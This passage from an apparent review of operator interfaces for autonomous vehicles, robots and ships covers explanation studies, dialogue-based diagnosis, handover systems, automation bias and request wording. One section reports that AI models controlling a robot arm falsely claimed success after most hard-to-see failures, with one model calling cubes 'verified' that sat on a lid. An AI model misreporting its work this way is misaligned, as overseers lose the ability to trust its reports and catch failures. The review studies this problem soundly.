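| Time to understand, non-technical group | 12.8 min | 7.1 min | 4.2 min |
| Root cause correct, non-technical group | 18% | 52% | 76% |

Someone could have scored well by simply repeating the structured explanation, which stated the root cause and recommended a fix. The experiment therefore mostly measures how quickly people take in a diagnosis, and provides little evidence of whether they could have judged it. The chatbot explanations are a fairer comparison than the raw log. Compared with them, the structured explanation gave the technical group a gain of 2.2 minutes and 21 percentage points.

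The accuracy figures are also less precise than they look. With ten people and one failure each, a score of 42% must include partial credit, but Joshi doesn't explain the scoring.

For a control room, the more important gap is that the study doesn't report giving participants a wrong explanation, so it can't show how many would have noticed. Participants' average confidence in the technical group rose from 3.2 to 6.1 out of 7, which would be a problem if it rose as much for wrong explanations. The software that sorted failures into types was right in 26 of 32 cases. It was right in 19 of the 21 cases where it was more than 80% confident, and in 7 of the other 11. An interface could therefore withhold the diagnosis when the software's confidence is low and show only the evidence.

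A machine's reports of its own failures can be especially unreliable. In *LEAF*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six AI models control a simulated robot arm in 40 tasks, each with a hidden trap. In one task, a transparent lid covered the box where the robot had to put two cubes. On this task and another where the failure was hard to see, the models reported success after 85% of their failed attempts.

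In 69% of the false claims by the two leading models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the model had detected something odd and explained it away. In the lid task, the arm stopped early on its way down. Opus 5.5 inferred that the cube had reached the bottom of the box, released it, and later reported that the cubes were "all resting flat and verified", although both were on top of the lid. An operator who received only that report would have had no reason to check the cubes.

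If Opus had reported that the arm stopped higher than expected, the operator could have asked why. Requests should therefore include what the machine observed as well as what it concluded. A correct diagnosis from a person could also help considerably, because the models could usually carry out the repair once they knew what was wrong. When the researchers revealed the hidden cause, Opus 5.5 recovered in 93% of runs, compared with 43% without that information, and GPT-6 Astra recovered in 71%, compared with 29%.

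### Diagnosing by dialogue

AURA lets the operator and the software work out the cause of an alarm together. One AI model turns the unusual readings into a written description. A second model, which can't move the robot, searches technical manuals and other approved sources, proposes a likely cause and discusses it with the operator until they agree. AURA then stores the confirmed diagnosis for the next time something similar happens.

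For example, the robot's compass might read 35 degrees when the simulated copy reads 2. At first, AURA can only describe the difference. Once an operator has traced such a difference to magnetic interference, AURA can suggest that cause when a similar one appears.

The researchers tested this in a water tank by pushing the robot or blocking its movement. Reaching a diagnosis took an average of 6.2 turns of dialogue with no stored cases and 1.8 with five. An expert also rated AURA's first descriptions as more specific with five stored cases, at 4.8 out of 5, up from 2.7 with none.

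These are signs of a more efficient conversation, but Buchholz and colleagues did not measure diagnostic accuracy, completion time or workload. The dialogue ended when the operator was more than 90% confident, which is a poor substitute for checking the diagnosis against a known answer. Only one expert gave the ratings, and the scale partly favoured the later trials because it defined a score of 3 as using past cases to identify a cause, which AURA could not do with an empty database.

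The memory could also preserve mistakes. If an operator wrongly confirms magnetic interference, the next operator may see that diagnosis first and agree with it. Buchholz and colleagues argue that no single wrong entry can dominate, because AURA ranks all stored cases by similarity. But with only five cases, a wrong one could easily be the closest match. It would be safer to store a diagnosis only after a technician has inspected the robot.

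### Acting while the operator gets ready

Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, found that unsafe human actions in the control of autonomous ships concentrate in handovers and emergencies. Christensen and colleagues' ship system acts during the handover. Software marks the water in a camera image and draws at most 15 short, straight paths clear of the shore and other obstacles. An AI model then selects one of these paths or holds position. If it selects a path, the vessel follows it at 1 knot until the operator takes over.

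The operator's joystick always works. The system first adds the operator's command at half strength to the software's, then gradually gives the operator full control. If the connection fails during this handover, the vessel goes back to steering itself.

At least 11 people judged which manoeuvres were acceptable in each of 40 harbour scenes containing a diver's flag, a person in the water, a fire or a warning sign. The best model chose an acceptable manoeuvre in 27 scenes. Holding position was acceptable in 18, and taking the path furthest to starboard in 20. The model's advantage over these fixed choices is encouraging but uncertain with so few scenes, and it still made an unacceptable choice in about a third of them.

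The system worked best when the hazard was obvious. In simulations of the ten fire scenes, the chosen manoeuvre left the vessel an average of 3.5 metres further from the fire after a minute, whereas keeping straight on brought it 4.3 metres closer. The models performed worst on the diver's flag, which is small and easily mistaken for a buoy. Sometimes they recommended slowing down and keeping clear without having recognised the hazard, and an operator could take this sensible advice as evidence that the software had identified it.

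Five live runs with a diver's flag showed that the handover could work on a real vessel, but the researchers raised each alert by hand, and the model took about 30 seconds to choose. The operators wanted short text and a constant, obvious sign of who was in control. They also disliked looking back and forth between the map and the camera, and asked for labels in the camera view. The study did not compare their workload or takeover times with and without the system.

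Stopping is usually safe enough for the delivery vehicles, so a system like this would add complexity for little gain. It makes more sense for a ship that may drift or a vehicle that has stopped on a level crossing. A company should also compare the software's manoeuvre with the simplest alternative in the same scenes, as these researchers did, because holding position was often the best choice.

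### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice instead of checking for oneself. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, an operator follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, for example by approving a route through a visible cordon. In an error of omission, an operator misses a hazard because the software didn't flag it.

In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested students who watched gauges in a simple flight simulator, some with an automated aid and some without. When the aid failed to flag an event, students who had it missed the event 41% of the time, while students without it missed the same events 3% of the time. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

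The effect also occurs among professionals, though its size varies widely. A 2012 review by Kate Goddard and colleagues pooled studies of computer advice, mostly in medicine, and found that wrong advice raised the risk of an incorrect decision by 26%. In a 2023 experiment, 27 radiologists assessed breast X-rays with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Even the most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% when the suggestion was right to 46% when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, it fell from 80% to 20%.

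A control room therefore needs to measure the bias in its own operators. It can show them the same unsafe scenes with no proposal and with a wrong one. If they miss 10% of the hazards without a proposal and 30% with a wrong one, the wrong proposals add 20 percentage points to the miss rate, or about 1.2 extra misses an hour at six unsafe plans an hour. Researchers disagree about whether such failures become more common as automation takes over more of the job, but this test doesn't depend on the answer.

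Researchers have tried several remedies:

- **Practice with failures.** In a 2008 experiment by Elin Bahner and colleagues, 24 people used an aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated process plant. Those who had seen the aid fail in training checked its later advice more thoroughly. Some people still followed a wrong diagnosis.
- **Warnings and a second person.** Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. Pairs of people made as many errors as individuals, so a second operator who sees the same advice may add little.
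- **Accountability.** In another experiment by the same group, people made fewer errors when they expected to have to justify their accuracy or overall performance. Holding them accountable for other things, such as speed, would not be expected to help in the same way.
- **Answering first.** Asking for the operator's own judgement before showing the software's reduced overreliance under time pressure in the experiments by Swaroop and colleagues, but took longer.

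None of these reliably prevents errors of omission, because when the software misses a hazard, the operator has no advice to question. The most direct way to reduce these errors is to keep giving operators something to find, such as planted hazards that the software has not flagged. A company can also have a second operator judge a sample of scenes without seeing the software's output, so that a software error doesn't mislead both people.

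### Wording the question

The wording of a request affects both what operators look at and what their answers mean. The online game by Ekpo and colleagues shows how large the effect can be. In one of its tasks, people had to connect two robot parts that had invented names, such as "Vornak". Some players could see labels with these names and others could not. This is how often they succeeded:

| What the request contained | Players with labels | Players without labels |
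|---|---|---|
| Part names only | 89% | 7% |
| Part names and a visible description | 94% | 58% |
| A visible description only | 86% | 69% |

An invented name is useless to someone without the label, so the 7% is unsurprising. Software terms can be just as obscure to a remote operator. An engineer may understand "Object unclassified, path cost exceeded", but "white lorry stopped in our lane, gap on the left is narrow" also shows the operator where to look. The table shows only an association, because the people who wrote the requests chose their own wording and may have differed in other ways.

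Players who found a request clearer also reported lower workload on the NASA-TLX, with a rank correlation of −0.68 for those without labels and −0.60 for those with them. Task outcome could explain some of this correlation, since players who had just failed may have rated the request as less clear and the workload as higher.

When three AI models wrote the requests, players still succeeded more often with the reference information (74%) than without it (58%). The researchers also tried two automatic ways of choosing among requests that people had written. One used only the task information in each request, and its choices worked for 87.5% of players with the reference information and 25% of those without. The other predicted which requests people in general would understand, and its choices worked for 62.5% of both groups. Each method chose only eight requests, so this isn't a firm result,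 but it suggests that a single wording may not suit both new and experienced operators.

Ekpo and colleagues studied instructions, whereas most remote assistance requests are questions. The delivery company could word its question about the lorry in at least four ways:

| Question | What the answer establishes | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| "Approve plan to pass on the left?" | Whether the operator accepts the plan | The easiest answer is yes |
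| "Is there room to pass on the left?" | Whether the gap is wide enough | The answer can be right and the plan unsafe |
| "Is this a delivery lorry that is unloading?" | Whether both things are true | A "no" doesn't show which part is false |
| "Why has the lorry stopped?" | The operator's diagnosis | It takes longer to answer |

The third question has the same fault as the prompt in the Austin school bus case. The fourth is best when a wrong answer could cause harm. To save time, the operator could choose from a short list: unloading, in a queue, broken down, emergency or police activity, something else, or cannot tell. The list gives some hints, but it also reminds the operator of explanations that the software's plan leaves out. The operator can then answer a second question about what the vehicle should do.

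The company can easily test these predictions by showing operators the same recorded scenes with different questions, then comparing missed hazards and completion times. The test should include scenes where the vehicle's question is the wrong one.

### An order of choice

It makes sense to start with help that costs little and does the least harm when it is wrong. For the delivery control room, whose vehicles can usually stop safely, a reasonable order is:

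1. **Rewrite the requests.** Use plain descriptions, ask one thing at a time and offer "cannot tell". This adds no new source of false information.
2. **Fix the alarms.** Replay recorded shifts to choose thresholds, group alerts that share a cause, and count how many true alarms operators act on.
3. **Show the evidence for a plan.** Put the main observation and the main doubt in the camera view, where the operator is already looking.
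4. **Add diagnoses or recommendations.** Withhold them when the software's confidence is low, and ask for the operator's judgement first when a mistake could injure someone.
5. **Automate the response.** Limit it to manoeuvres that people have approved in advance, and keep it easy to override.

A ship operator may have to start with the last item, because a vessel often can't stop and wait. Vibration is worth trying in visually demanding jobs once a simpler sound or on-screen arrow has proved inadequate.

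If operators catch enough hazards in time once the requests have been rewritten, the company can stop there. Otherwise, it should add one kind of help at a time and test it on three sets of similar scenes, one with correct help, one with wrong help and one with none. If an addition makes operators faster but leads them to miss more unsafe plans, the company should remove it or restrict it to requests where a mistake would only cause a delay.
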